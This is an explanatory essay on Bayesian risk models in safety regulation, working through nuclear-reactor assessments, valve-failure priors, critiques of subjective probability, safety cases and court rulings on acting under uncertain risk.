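# Bayesian risk models and regulators' demand for objective evidence

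## Two meanings of probability in a risk model

A Bayesian risk model estimates how likely a system is to fail when there are too few past failures to estimate this from the record alone. Analysts combine the available data with the judgement of specialists and state the result as a probability. The method developed around nuclear reactors in the 1970s, and analysts have since applied it, or something close to it, to spacecraft, waste repositories, medicines and, lately, AI models. Regulators who license such things also ask for objective evidence, meaning records, measurements or test results that someone other than the applicant can check. A model can meet this demand fairly easily for common failures, but rare ones leave little to check, and much of the final probability depends on judgement.

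Suppose a regulator must decide whether a reactor may run for another twenty years, and no reactor of that design has ever melted its core. Dividing accidents by years of operation gives a rate of zero, which nobody believes. Waiting for better data doesn't avoid the decision, because the plant either runs or stands idle in the meantime. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) write that major decisions usually depend on rare events for which significant data are lacking.

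After the Fukushima Dai-ichi accidents of 2011, several researchers pooled all the world's reactors and counted accidents across them. Pooling makes the strong assumption that every plant has the same design and operates under the same conditions. Siu and colleagues reject this assumption because risk depends heavily on the details of each plant and because operators have changed their plants in response to earlier accidents and analyses. Even a simple count therefore involves a judgement about which plants are comparable.

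### Frequency and degree of belief

"Probability" has two meanings. Frequency probability is the share of comparable trials, over a long run, in which an event occurs. Subjective probability is a person's or group's degree of belief based on stated information, and it must obey the rules of probability. Statisticians have argued for two centuries over which is the real one. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, the source of much of modern risk analysis's vocabulary, held that both schools were right and were talking about different things.

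Kaplan and Garrick use a lottery to define degrees of belief as numbers. A blindfolded person draws one coupon from a well-mixed basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Everyone has some level of confidence that the coupon will bear the number 632 or lower, and by agreement that level is called "probability 0.632". A person who gives a horse a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow is then as confident in the horse as in drawing such a coupon, even though tomorrow's race will happen only once. In *On the Quantification of Uncertainty and Enhancing Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, the statistician Nozer Singpurwalla (2008) uses an older definition from Bruno de Finetti, in which a probability expresses the odds at which a person would accept either side of a bet. The person's bets must also be coherent, meaning that taken together they respect the rules of probability.

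Uncertainty can be divided in a similar way. When you roll two fair dice, the most likely total is seven, with probability 6/36, and no amount of study will improve the forecast for the next roll. Engineers call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty. If the dice may be loaded, the long-run share of sevens is also unknown, but a thousand rolls would give a good estimate of it. This second kind of uncertainty is called epistemic. It comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information could reduce it. A risk model contains both kinds. An engineer who knew that a valve fails on average once in 300 demands would still not know which demand it will fail on. Usually she also does not know whether the rate is one in 300 or one in 30.

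Kaplan and Garrick combine both meanings of probability in what they call "probability of frequency". The analyst treats the long-run frequency as a fixed but unknown quantity, φ, and draws a curve to show how likely she thinks each possible value is. A narrow curve means that she knows φ well. If someone insists on a single number for the next trial, she can give the mean of the curve, but the mean doesn't show how uncertain she is about φ, because a narrow curve and a very wide one can have the same mean.

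### How analysts build a probabilistic risk assessment

The standard risk model for a complex installation is the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists accident sequences and estimates how often each occurs and with what harm. Its builders work from three questions that Kaplan and Garrick posed: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each line of the answer is a triplet consisting of a scenario s, its likelihood p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole set:

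R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the same formula in its definition of risk, and Paté-Cornell (2025) still cites the paper on how to describe risk in numbers. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the popular shorthand "probability times consequence" because it treats a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever their products match.

*How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) describes the steps of an assessment. Analysts first define the end states they want to avoid. Then they look for initiating events, which are disturbances to normal operation that could lead to those end states if nothing stopped them. They use event trees and fault trees to trace the routes from initiating events to end states, estimate the probability of each route, and rank the results. Independent experts then review the whole assessment, and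 Apostolakis holds that nobody should act on an assessment without this review.

In a risk model of a small invented plant, the end state is damage to the reactor core and the initiating event is the loss of electricity from the grid. Training slides of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission use a distribution for this event with a mean of about 0.036 per year of reactor operation, or once in 28 years. An event tree starts from the initiating event and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails. Here the branches are whether the two standby generators start and, if they do not, whether grid power returns before the core overheats. A fault tree works backward from a failure, such as "neither generator starts", and breaks it down into failures of single components joined by AND and OR.

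For a component that fails to start when called on, the same slides use a distribution with a mean of about 0.005, one failure in 200 attempts. If the two generators fail independently, the chance that both do is 0.005 × 0.005, or one in 40,000. Say there is also one chance in ten that the grid returns too late. The frequency of the whole sequence is then

0.036 × 0.000025 × 0.1 = 0.00000009 per year,

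roughly once in eleven million years. But generators do not always fail independently. A bad delivery of fuel or a repeated maintenance mistake can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose the analyst puts the chance of that at one in 4,000. The chance of losing both generators rises to 0.000275, and the sequence now occurs about once in a million years. One extra line in the fault tree, and very possibly the line with the least data behind it, has multiplied the answer by eleven.

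A real PRA contains thousands of such sequences. Some assessments stop at core damage (Level 1), while others continue to the release of radioactive material from the plant (Level 2) or to its off-site effects (Level 3).

Data enter this structure mostly at the bottom. Pumps, valves and generators are numerous and operators test them often, so their failure rates are based on actual counts. Using these rates still takes some judgement, because the counts tend to be industry averages and the plant in question may not be average. *Generic Failure Data* reproduces American figures whose compilers warn users to check whether the averages are consistent with the plant's own record before combining the two.

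The higher levels of the model depend more on judgement. Sometimes this is because data are missing. Apostolakis singles out errors of commission, in which a crew does something that makes an accident worse, as something assessments of the time did not handle well. Those assessments also left out cases where crews improvised their way out of trouble, so they could have overestimated or underestimated the risk. In other places, analysts need judgement to choose a model. Multiplying the two generators' failure rates together assumes that they fail independently, and testing a single generator provides no evidence about whether they do. Apostolakis credits analysts with restraint on software. Many published models treat a program as a black box and assign it a failure rate, but analysts had declined to use them because the assumptions were dubious.

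The list of accidents may also be incomplete. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* points out that a probability always belongs to a specified event, so knowing the chance of a power failure does not tell someone what else may go wrong with the electrical system. Siu and colleagues concede that no practical method can guarantee finding every important scenario. They claim only that PRA's systematic search finds combinations that looser methods would miss. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the first full PRA of nuclear power plants, had objected that its list might be incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick answered them by adding category N + 1, "other", which holds everything that nobody has thought of. The analyst must give it a probability like any other category, and can use Bayes' theorem to weigh the one piece of evidence that is always available, that nothing in the category has happened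 yet.

### Bayes' theorem and the valve

In words, the theorem runs as follows. To find how strongly to believe a hypothesis after seeing some evidence, take the belief held beforehand, multiply it by how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and divide by how probable the evidence was overall. For an unknown frequency φ and evidence E,

p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) / p(E).

Here p(φ) is the prior, the probability distribution for φ before the new data, p(φ | E) is the posterior, the distribution after the new data, and p(E | φ) is the likelihood. The mathematics is uncontroversial. One can calculate the probability that two things are both true by starting from either one, and Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, derives the theorem in a couple of lines by setting the two calculations equal. The controversy is over where p(φ) is supposed to come from.

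In Kaplan and Garrick's example, an analyst wants to know how often the turbine at a certain plant will trip, that is, shut itself down. She bases her prior on her general knowledge of how engineers design and run such turbines and on the experience of similar plants. The evidence is the plant's own record of how many trips it has had in how many years. This method seems sensible, but two competent engineers could follow it and write down different priors, so we need to know how much the difference would matter.

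A valve must open when an operator calls for it, but its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when next called upon, is unknown. An optimist describes her belief about the pfd with a Beta(1, 99) distribution, which has a mean of 0.01. A pessimist uses Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 0.1, ten times higher.

Beta distributions are convenient here because updating them takes only addition. The curve for Beta(a, b) is proportional to φᵃ⁻¹(1 − φ)ᵇ⁻¹, and its mean is a/(a + b). If the valve has a pfd of φ, the chance that it opens n times in a row is (1 − φ)ⁿ. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two, which adds n to the second exponent. So after n demands without a failure, the posterior is Beta(a, b + n), with mean a/(a + b + n). Loosely, the analyst treats a and b as counts of failures and successes she has already seen.

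| Demands without failure | Optimist's mean pfd | Pessimist's mean pfd | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/100 | 1/10 | 10 |
| 5 | 1/105 | 1/15 | 7 |
| 50 | 1/150 | 1/60 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 1/300 | 1/210 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,100 | 1/1,010 | 1.1 |

After 200 demands without a failure, the tenfold disagreement shrinks to a factor of about 1.4, and for most purposes it no longer matters whose prior the regulator adopts. After five demands, the factor is still seven. The optimist's estimate has hardly changed, because her prior is already equivalent to a hundred trials and five more successes add little.

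The rarer the failure, the longer this early stage lasts. If the two analysts start instead from one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, using Beta(1, 9999) and Beta(1, 999), the same 200 clean demands leave their estimates a factor of 8.5 apart. It would take 20,000 clean demands to bring the estimates as close as they came for the valve. Engineers could perhaps cycle a valve 20,000 times on a test bench, but they can't test a whole power station for accidents that way, so the prior matters most for the events that a regulator most wants to know about.

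A further difficulty does not show up in the table because both analysts chose priors with a = 1. Over a long run without failures, the posterior mean comes close to a/n, so the ratio between two analysts' estimates approaches the ratio between their values of a. Suppose a colleague agrees with the optimist that the mean pfd is 0.01 but describes her belief by Beta(0.1, 9.9). She thinks the valve is probably excellent but could be very poor. She puts about two thirds of her probability on a pfd below one in a thousand, while the optimist puts less than a tenth there. After 200 clean demands, her mean is 1/2,100 and the optimist's is 1/300. Their estimates now differ by a factor of seven, on the same evidence and with no mistake on either side, and more successes will push the factor towards ten. Data generally outweigh the prior when the record includes failures. When it contains only successes,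 both estimates approach zero, but the ratio between them need not shrink. If a regulator has set a limit of one in a thousand, the colleague's estimate after 200 clean demands meets it and the optimist's does not.

The category of accidents that nobody has thought of is an extreme case of the same thing. By definition, its record contains no failures, because analysts would have given any accident that occurred its own entry. Kaplan and Garrick are right that a clean record is evidence and that Bayes' theorem applies to it. But the result will depend heavily on the prior, and it is hard to see what could support a prior for such a category.

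### The case for the Bayesian reading

The main reason to build a safety case on subjective probability is that the frequency reading requires data that analysts lack for many events. Singpurwalla notes that a frequentist PRA needs hard data, and preferably a lot of it, on every basic event in its trees. That requirement suits valves and small electronics, which exist in large populations, but it is hard to meet for a failure that two generators share, or for an operator's slip during an accident that has never happened. A specialist who has worked with such generators for thirty years knows something relevant, but her knowledge is not the outcome of a repeated trial, so a theory of long-run frequencies cannot use it. Apostolakis (1990), in *The Concept of Probability in Safety Assessments of Technological Systems*, concluded that subjective probability is the right framework for assessing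 rare events because it lets analysts combine expert opinion with test results and operating statistics under one set of rules. Kaplan and Garrick had earlier defined statistics as the science of handling data and probability as the science of handling the lack of data, so they considered insufficient data a reason to use probability.

A second defence is that safety decisions rely on judgement with or without a risk model. Traditional safety engineers add a spare pump or a thicker wall because they think a failure is likely enough to guard against. Apostolakis observes that this reasoning also involves probabilities, though it doesn't put numbers on them. To critics who say that the probabilities of severe accidents cannot be realistically calculated, he replies that they seem to want failures divided by trials, whereas analysts assess well-defended systems that produce few failures. He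 adds that experienced analysts grow more suspicious as the reported probabilities get lower, and that risk numbers are never the sole basis of a responsible decision. This is a good reply to people who would discard the numbers, but a weaker one to people who ask whether a particular number is right.

Experience can sometimes answer that question after the fact. Critics of risk assessment at NASA often cited old studies that put the chance of losing a space shuttle as low as one in 100,000 flights, when the agency had lost two in 113 by 2003. Apostolakis points instead to an early quantitative assessment whose analysts were 90% confident that the chance was between one in 230 and one in 76. Over 113 flights, a rate of one in 76 would bring about 1.5 losses on average and a rate of one in 230 about 0.5, so two losses are unremarkable at the higher rate and unlucky at the lower. At one in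 100,000, the chance of two or more losses is below one in a million. The 113 flights, two of which killed their crews, were therefore enough to discredit the estimate of one in 100,000, but not to show which end of the analysts' interval was closer to the truth.

Kaplan and Garrick also made a stronger claim, which bears most directly on what a regulator wants. Following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, they argued that a probability is subjective in that it describes a state of knowledge, but that two rational beings with the same total knowledge must assign the same probability. If so, a well-made risk assessment is objective in every sense that matters and does not depend on the assessor's personality. Kaplan later proposed replacing the term "subjective" with "evidence-based" probability, defined as the degree of confidence that the evidence dictates through Bayes' theorem.

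The valve example shows the problem with this claim. The optimist and the pessimist both apply Bayes' theorem correctly to get from prior to posterior. To reach the same answer, they would have to pool everything they know about valves and then follow a rule that turns general engineering knowledge into a single distribution. Kaplan and Garrick explain what kinds of information belong in the prior, but they give no rule that would lead two engineers to derive the same prior from it. Other Bayesians do not expect one. For Singpurwalla, a subjective probability is personal. It can differ between individuals, and it may change without new information, merely because the person's frame of mind has changed. He grants that many people object to the routine use of such probabilities, most of all in public policy, where some degree of objectivity is paramount. He advises using frequentist methods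 alongside the Bayesian ones wherever hard data on the basic events exist, as a check on the result.

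## What regulators mean by objective evidence

The formal definition of objective evidence comes from ISO 9000, the quality management vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The 2015 edition defines it as "data supporting the existence or verity of something". ERA's *Objective evidence*, a glossary entry of the European Union Agency for Railways, gives this wording with two notes. One note allows data from observation, measurement, test or "other means". The other explains that evidence for an audit generally consists of records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant and verifiable. ERA's *Data*, in the same glossary, defines data as "facts about an object".

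Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) uses narrower wording. For its inspectors, objective evidence is a fact that has been or can be documented and that rests on observations, measurements or tests others can verify. According to the CAA's *GM 21.B.225(a) Objective evidence*, inspectors generally find it in documents and manuals, in products, and in what they see and hear on the manufacturer's site, including interview answers.

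American rules for medical devices used to define verification as "confirmation by examination and provision of objective evidence that specified requirements have been fulfilled" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Quality System Regulation*). To validate a manufacturing process, a company had to establish by objective evidence that the process consistently gave a result within its specifications. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since replaced this rule, and the new one took effect on 2 February 2026 (FDA, *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, 2026). The current text doesn't contain the words "objective evidence" (eCFR, *Quality Management System Regulation*, 2024). It adopts the definitions in ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices, and in clause 3 of ISO 9000, so the phrase now applies to American manufacturers through ISO's definitions.

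The FDA also specified the 2015 edition. ISO (2026) published a fifth edition in May 2026, so the US rule now refers to a superseded vocabulary. ISO's comparison of the two editions shows that the 2015 text also advised managers to act on evidence "balanced with experience and intuition". That advice was outside clause 3, and the FDA did not adopt it.

Suppose five engineers sign a form on which each estimates that a relief valve will fail about once in a thousand demands. The form is a record, and an auditor can verify that the engineers signed it. Under these definitions, it is objective evidence of what the engineers believe, but their belief is not a fact about the valve.

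The definitions also assume that someone can check whether a requirement is met. If a pump is specified to deliver five millilitres an hour, the manufacturer can measure its output on a bench. A limit of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of operation is also a specification, but no bench test can check it. It is much less clear what regulators want when they ask for objective evidence that a reactor meets such a limit.

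### Four demands in one phrase

A regulator who asks for objective evidence may want a claim that can be tested, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong. A claim about how much fluid a pump delivers, for example, can be refuted by measuring the fluid. She may also want a result that is repeatable, so that a second competent assessor would reach it from the same material. She may want a result that doesn't depend on the opinion of anyone who gains from approval. Finally, she may want to know the error rate of her own procedure, meaning how often it approves something she should have refused.

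An assessment can meet some of these demands without meeting all of them. People often treat the demands as one, perhaps because a good laboratory test meets them all. A regulator could decree that every new valve has a pfd of one in a hundred. Any clerk could repeat the assessment, and no applicant's opinion would affect it, but the figure might be badly wrong for a particular valve. An expert with no stake in the outcome satisfies the demand for independence, but another such expert may disagree with her.

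The requirement for a known error rate can mean two things. Suppose a regulator wants valves that fail at most once in a thousand demands, and approves any valve that opens 200 times in a row. A bad valve that fails once in a hundred demands has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of passing. Calculating this doesn't require a prior. But 13% is the share of bad valves that are approved, and the regulator may care more about the share of approved valves that are bad, which also depends on how many of the submitted valves are bad. If one in ten is bad and the rest practically never fail, about 1.5% of approved valves are bad. If half are bad, the same test gives about 12%.

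A regulator can look up how earlier valve submissions turned out, but a new type of reactor has no earlier submissions, so her estimate of how many such designs are unsafe is a prior. Regulators who insist on a known error rate generally mean the share of bad products that pass, because it depends only on the test and on how bad the product is. Medicines regulators, for instance, limit the type I error rate, which is how often a trial would declare success if the drug had no effect.

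### How subjective probability fares

A subjective probability is hardest to test when it concerns a single rare event. If an analyst gives a reactor a one-in-a-million chance of a core meltdown next year, a year without one fits her estimate, and a meltdown would not strictly disprove it. The shuttle losses showed that observation can expose a wildly wrong estimate for a repeated operation, but it helps much less with a moderate disagreement or a plant that has no operating record.

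The Bayesian calculation itself is repeatable. Two analysts who start from the same prior, model and data must get the same posterior, and a third can check their arithmetic. But Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, a paper from a process-safety research centre in Texas, warn that independent analysts can reach results that differ by orders of magnitude, depending on what starting material they consider reasonable.

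Independence from the applicant is a harder test to meet. Applicants usually know their own plant best, so their engineers tend to write the risk model and choose the priors. In the valve example, only the wider of two priors with the same mean led to an estimate within the limit after 200 demands without a failure. An applicant who wants approval could choose the wider prior. Since a prior represents someone's belief, the regulator would have trouble showing that the applicant didn't hold it.

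A Bayesian procedure can meet the requirement for a known error rate. Suppose the regulator approves a valve once the posterior mean falls to one in a thousand, and refuses it if it fails before then. With the narrower prior, Beta(1, 99), approval takes 900 demands without a failure, and a bad valve that fails once in a hundred demands is approved about one time in 8,500. With the wider prior, Beta(0.1, 9.9), approval takes only 90, and the same bad valve is approved 40% of the time. Anyone can do this calculation without believing either prior, and the regulator can use it to see how often she would approve a bad valve if she accepted the applicant's prior. The calculation works because the valve can be tested repeatedly. For a core-damage accident there are no demands to count, so the regulator would have to calculate the error rate inside the same model that she is trying to check.

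### Can facts show a prior to be wrong?

The philosopher of science Mario Bunge argues in *Bayesianism* (2008) that Bayesianism is unscientific. He says that a scientific hypothesis must be testable, and that Bayesians themselves concede that facts can neither prove nor disprove a probability evaluation, because it only measures somebody's belief. He takes this concession from de Finetti. He also quotes the Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley, who said he did not know what a "right" prior would mean, since the theory was about coherence and not about right or wrong.

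The argument rests on Bunge's view that probability applies only to random processes, such as gene mutation or the drips of a leaky tap, and that an estimate of it should be as objective as an estimate of length or weight. A die in a shaken cup has a probability of 1/6 of landing on any given face. Once it has landed, he holds, a person who hasn't looked is merely ignorant of the result, and probability doesn't apply to that ignorance. By the same reasoning, he regards NASA's probabilistic risk assessments as a misuse of the mathematics, because a spacecraft component fails through a chain of causes rather than at random.

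Bunge's position would rule out much of what regulators accept as hard data. An emergency generator's failure to start also has a cause, such as a flat battery or a blocked filter. Bunge allows that statisticians may count such failures in a population, but he denies that the count gives a probability for any individual generator. A licensing authority has to decide about an individual plant, so if it applied his view consistently, it would have to give up the frequency-based estimates for pumps and generators as well as the experts' guesses.

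One of his examples also fails because it switches populations partway through. He supposes that a Bayesian would set the probability of infection to 1 for a patient known to carry HIV. Bayes' theorem then makes the probability of AIDS given infection equal to the plain probability of AIDS, which he considers absurd. But once the probability of infection is 1, the plain probability of AIDS already refers to an infected patient, so the equation is trivially true. In a whole population with, say, 1% infected and 0.2% with AIDS, the theorem gives a probability of AIDS given infection of 0.2/1, or 20%.

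The premise about testing is much harder to dismiss. Lindley's answer is coherence, which does give an assessor something to check. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a pump fails, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, has spent $1.20 to get $1 back. A reviewer can find errors of this kind in a risk model, for instance by checking that the branch probabilities in an event tree add up to 1. Bunge objects that people's actual judgements break the rules of probability, as experiments by Daniel Kahneman and others found. This doesn't count against coherence, which is a standard for how people ought to reason rather than a description of how they think.

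Coherence is still a weak safeguard for a regulator. The optimist and the pessimist about the valve were both coherent, though they disagreed by a factor of ten, and an applicant who was nearly certain that the valve never fails would be coherent too. A second assessor can confirm that the applicant's numbers fit together, but she may still arrive at different numbers herself. Coherence also does not keep the applicant's interest out of the numbers, and it has no bearing on how often the valve will fail.

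Calibration goes further, because it compares stated probabilities with how often the events occur. A single dry day doesn't show that a forecaster was wrong to give a 70% chance of rain. But if she gives that forecast on 500 days and it rains on 200 of them, she is overestimating the chance of rain. Bunge considers probabilities in weather reports improper because weather has causes, but anyone who records the forecasts and the weather can still check them. His syllogism therefore proves less than he wanted, because facts can refute the claim that a person's degrees of belief are a reliable guide, even if they can't refute a single degree of belief. A regulator who makes the comparison herself also learns about error rates without relying on the applicant's opinion.

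This method needs many judgements on events that actually happen. Suppose an expert assesses 100 unrelated accidents and gives each a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in the coming year. If she is right, the probability that none of them occurs is 90%. If every accident is ten times as likely as she said, that probability is still 37%. A year without accidents would therefore barely distinguish a good expert from one who is dangerously optimistic. The regulator can score the expert on more common events, such as pump failures, and assume that her skill carries over to rare ones, but that assumption is itself a judgement, and the regulator cannot test it with those scores.

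Engineers have made much the same complaint from practice. Aboura (2010), in *The Inapplicability of the Concept of Subjective Probability*, admires the elegance of the Bayesian definition but calls it a hard sell. He sees no issue when data soon outweigh the prior, and engineers can then enjoy the convenience of updating. When data are few, he seriously questions the whole approach, because Bayesians have made very little progress on ways to support a prior, assess it, or calibrate the person who supplied it. He does describe a case in bridge maintenance in which an analyst can assess the expert. His complaint is narrower than Bunge's but more damaging for a regulator, because he accepts that subjective probability makes sense and asks only for the quality control a regulator would expect of any other instrument.

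### Probabilities that rest on weak knowledge

A regulator might trust the analyst entirely and still be misled by a probability reported as a single number. *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment* (Aven and Zio, 2010) describes two hypothetical situations in which an analyst assigns a probability of 0.7. In one she has a substantial body of relevant data, and in the other she has almost none. A reader who sees only the probability cannot tell which situation it came from.

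The weak point is often an assumption the analyst made before assigning any probabilities. Aven and Zio give the example of an offshore platform, where analysts estimate the chance of deaths on the assumption that the structure will withstand a certain accidental load. If the structure actually fails at a lower load, the estimate leaves out that danger. Bayesians acknowledge this dependence on assumptions by writing P(A | K) for the probability of an event A given background knowledge K, but in practice they often leave K out. An analyst can treat parts of K as uncertain and assign probabilities to them, but not to all of K, because each new probability depends on some background knowledge of its own.

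One standard answer is Kaplan and Garrick's curve, whose width shows how well the analyst knows a long-run frequency. Aven and Zio accept this where such a frequency can be defined, but they doubt that it always can be. Defining a frequency requires a population of similar situations, and for a unique plant the analyst has to imagine one. For a terrorist attack, they think the idea makes no sense.

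Other researchers replace single probabilities with intervals. Aven and Zio report a comparison for the standby liquid control system of a boiling-water reactor, a backup means of shutting the reactor down. When the analysts described every component's failure rate by a probability distribution, the system's probability of failure on demand had a mean of 0.0179 and a 95th percentile of 0.0603. In a second version, they used full distributions only where they thought the information justified them, and used weaker descriptions that yield bounds for the rest. They could then say only that the chance of the failure probability being below 0.01 was between 0.214 and 0.608, which leaves open whether it is more likely than not to be that low.

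Lindley and other Bayesians considered such intervals an unnecessary complication. Aven and Zio recount that José Bernardo and Adrian Smith compared a probability with the reading of an instrument. Someone who can tell only that a value lies between 3.126 and 3.135 writes down 3.13 and carries on, knowing that every measurement has limits. The comparison is fair when the interval is too narrow to affect the decision, but it doesn't help much with an interval from 0.214 to 0.608, which is the kind regulators worry about. Aven and Zio admit that nobody has a convincing way to use the alternative theories in practical risk assessment, and that decision makers would typically reject them as confusing.

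They recommend that analysts continue to give their degrees of belief, but also set out the knowledge and assumptions behind them, show how the results change when the assumptions change, and describe in words the uncertainties they cannot quantify. The biostatisticians Donald Berry and Dalene Stangl, whom Bunge quotes, similarly argued that differences of opinion are normal in health science and that a method which shows them openly is more honest. Bunge objects that a biomedical model should describe diseases, not experts' opinions of them.

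If the applicant has to disclose the prior, the regulator can replace it with her own and see whether the plant still meets the limit, so the result no longer depends on an interested party's opinion. A second assessor who gets a different answer can trace the difference to a particular line of the model. The two may still disagree about that line, though, and listing an assumption doesn't test it or show how often plants that rely on it turn out to be unsafe. Pasman and Rogers call it essential to discuss uncertainties and present ranges, but regret that this is still uncommon in practice.

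### A tool for argument

Some defenders of risk models give up the comparison with measurement. They see a safety analysis as a structured way to argue about a plant, and they think a critic who asks whether its final figure is accurate misunderstands its purpose. Aven and Zio express the common position among risk analysts with the phrase "risk-informed, not risk-based", meaning that decision-makers use the model but also weigh matters the analysts left out.

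Safety regulators in Britain have built this idea into the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Pasman and Rogers give the example of a manufacturer who claims that a pacemaker's failure rate is no more than one in 100,000 per year. The manufacturer breaks the claim down into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and separately argues why the whole deserves confidence. Reviewers can challenge any part of the argument. A laboratory can test many of the smaller claims, such as those on battery life, and an independent reviewer doesn't have to take the manufacturer's word for the rest.

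Two reviewers might not be equally convinced by the same safety case. Several groups have tried to calculate confidence in a safety case, some with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that pass probabilities from the evidence up to the main claim. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, whose work Pasman and Rogers summarise, examined twelve such techniques, including five that used Bayesian networks and computed the probabilities in different ways. Graydon and Holloway found that each of the twelve gave an implausible result in at least one case. Under the argument view, there is therefore still no repeatable way to reach a verdict and no known rate of wrong approvals.

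A regulator who applies a numerical limit treats the risk estimate as a measurement, whatever the analysts intended. An estimate of 0.9 in 100,000 may win approval where 1.1 in 100,000 would not. Analysts sometimes reply that they trust their models only to compare options, but Miller (2018), in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, points out that comparison can make the errors worse. If the risk of one design is 5, give or take 1, and that of another is 4, give or take 1, and the errors are independent, the difference could be anything from −1 to 3, so the analyst cannot be sure which design is safer. Shared errors do less harm. If both estimates are ten times too high, the ranking is unchanged, though the apparent benefit of choosing the better design is also ten times too high.

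Rejecting probability would not remove judgement from the decision, since traditional safety engineering also relied on judgement, as Apostolakis observed. Engineers chose the worst accidents they considered credible and designed the plant to withstand them. Such a requirement appeals strongly to regulators because they can inspect whether the plant meets it. But somebody had to decide which accidents were credible, and Aven and Zio see strong elements of subjectivity and arbitrariness in that choice. For example, an inspector can verify that a wall will hold back a six-metre flood, but this does not show whether six metres was the right height.

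### What the law accepts

Courts and legislators have generally not required proof before a regulator may act on a risk. The leading American decision is *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the permitted concentration of benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one, reasoning that no level of a carcinogen was known to be safe. The Supreme Court set the new limit aside. In the main opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the agency first had to show that the existing exposure posed a significant risk. As a rough guide, he wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be.

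Stevens let the agency make cautious assumptions if a body of reputable scientific thought supported them, and he did not require a precise calculation or anything close to scientific certainty. He thus allowed judgement whose grounds other scientists could recognise, which is closer to requiring independence than testability. The burden of proof in the benzene case was on the regulator, which had to show that a danger existed, whereas an applicant for a reactor licence has to show that the plant is safe, so missing data count against the applicant.

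German drug law goes further towards acting on incomplete evidence. Osimani, Russo and Williamson (2011), in *Scientific Evidence and the Law*, trace this to the tranquilliser Contergan, the German brand of thalidomide, which was sold there from 1957 to 1961. By their figures, it caused severe birth defects in more than 6,000 children and killed 2,500 people. The court ended the trial in December 1970 without deciding who was responsible, but it set out how companies should behave in future. Proving scientifically that a drug causes harm takes time and many patients, some of whom are harmed before the proof is complete. The court held that the company must bear the risk during that time, and that even a suspicion of low probability can call for prompt action.

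The German Medicines Act of 1976 prohibits a drug if there is a "well-founded suspicion", based on current medical knowledge, that its proper use has harmful effects beyond a tolerable level. A new theoretical finding about a substance can justify this suspicion without evidence from injured patients. The authority must intervene at a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is more serious, and it may tolerate more risk when patients have a greater need for the drug.

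Osimani and colleagues formalise the principle as a comparison of expected utilities, in which each possible outcome has a value and a probability, and the authority chooses the option with the higher total. In a stripped-down version, let b be the benefit that patients lose if the authority withdraws the drug, h the harm if the suspicion is true, and p the probability that it is true. The authority should withdraw the drug when

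p × h > b, that is, when p > b/h.

If the harm is a rash that counts for twice as much as the drug's benefit, the authority should wait until the suspicion is more likely true than false. If the harm is a thousand times the benefit, a probability of one in a thousand is enough to act. The formula matches what the German court wanted, including the allowance for drugs that patients badly need. It also shows that the decision depends on a probability for which there may be hardly any data.

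Osimani and colleagues note that German law has no practical or formal rule for how strong a suspicion must be, and they connect this vagueness with cases in which companies withdrew drugs far too late. They propose objective Bayesianism as the most plausible source of the probabilities. This view is close to that of Jaynes and includes a rule for setting priors where the evidence runs out. If it works, two authorities with the same evidence would reach the same probability and neither could adjust it to suit a manufacturer, although the probability they agreed on could still be wrong.

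Keith Miller, a British safety consultant, doubts that estimated accident probabilities would be much use in court. British law requires operators to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", but Miller points out that it does not require them to calculate the risk. After a major accident, the operator will almost inevitably face a court, and the safety case will be a key part of its defence. Evidence in court must be admissible and relevant, and Miller argues that a quantified risk assessment cannot meet these requirements. He recommends a well-reasoned written argument instead.

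Miller's best support comes from the data on leaks. Most recorded leaks in the process industries are small and come from worn seals and badly tightened bolts, whereas major accidents have come from brittle fracture, design errors or mistakes in reconnecting equipment. Analysts estimate the frequency of large leaks by fitting a curve through all of them, which Miller likens to predicting cancer rates from data on the common cold. This is a serious objection to the relevance of those figures, but it applies to other risk models only to the extent that they extrapolate in the same way. It is also one practitioner's reading of legal principle, not a court's ruling.

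Miller also cites the trial of Sally Clark, an English mother whom a jury convicted of murdering her two infant children. An expert witness had put the chance of two cot deaths at one in 73 million. That was the probability of the deaths if she was innocent, but the jury needed the probability that she was innocent given the deaths. Miller puts that at about 94%, or odds of 15 to 1 in her favour. She spent three years in prison before her lawyers got the conviction overturned. The mistake is the same as confusing the share of bad valves that pass a test, which is 13%, with the share of approved valves that are bad. The case can be used as an argument against numbers in court, but it also supports using them, because the court needed Bayes' theorem and a prior to get from one probability to the other. The prior here was an estimate of how rare it is for a mother to kill two children.

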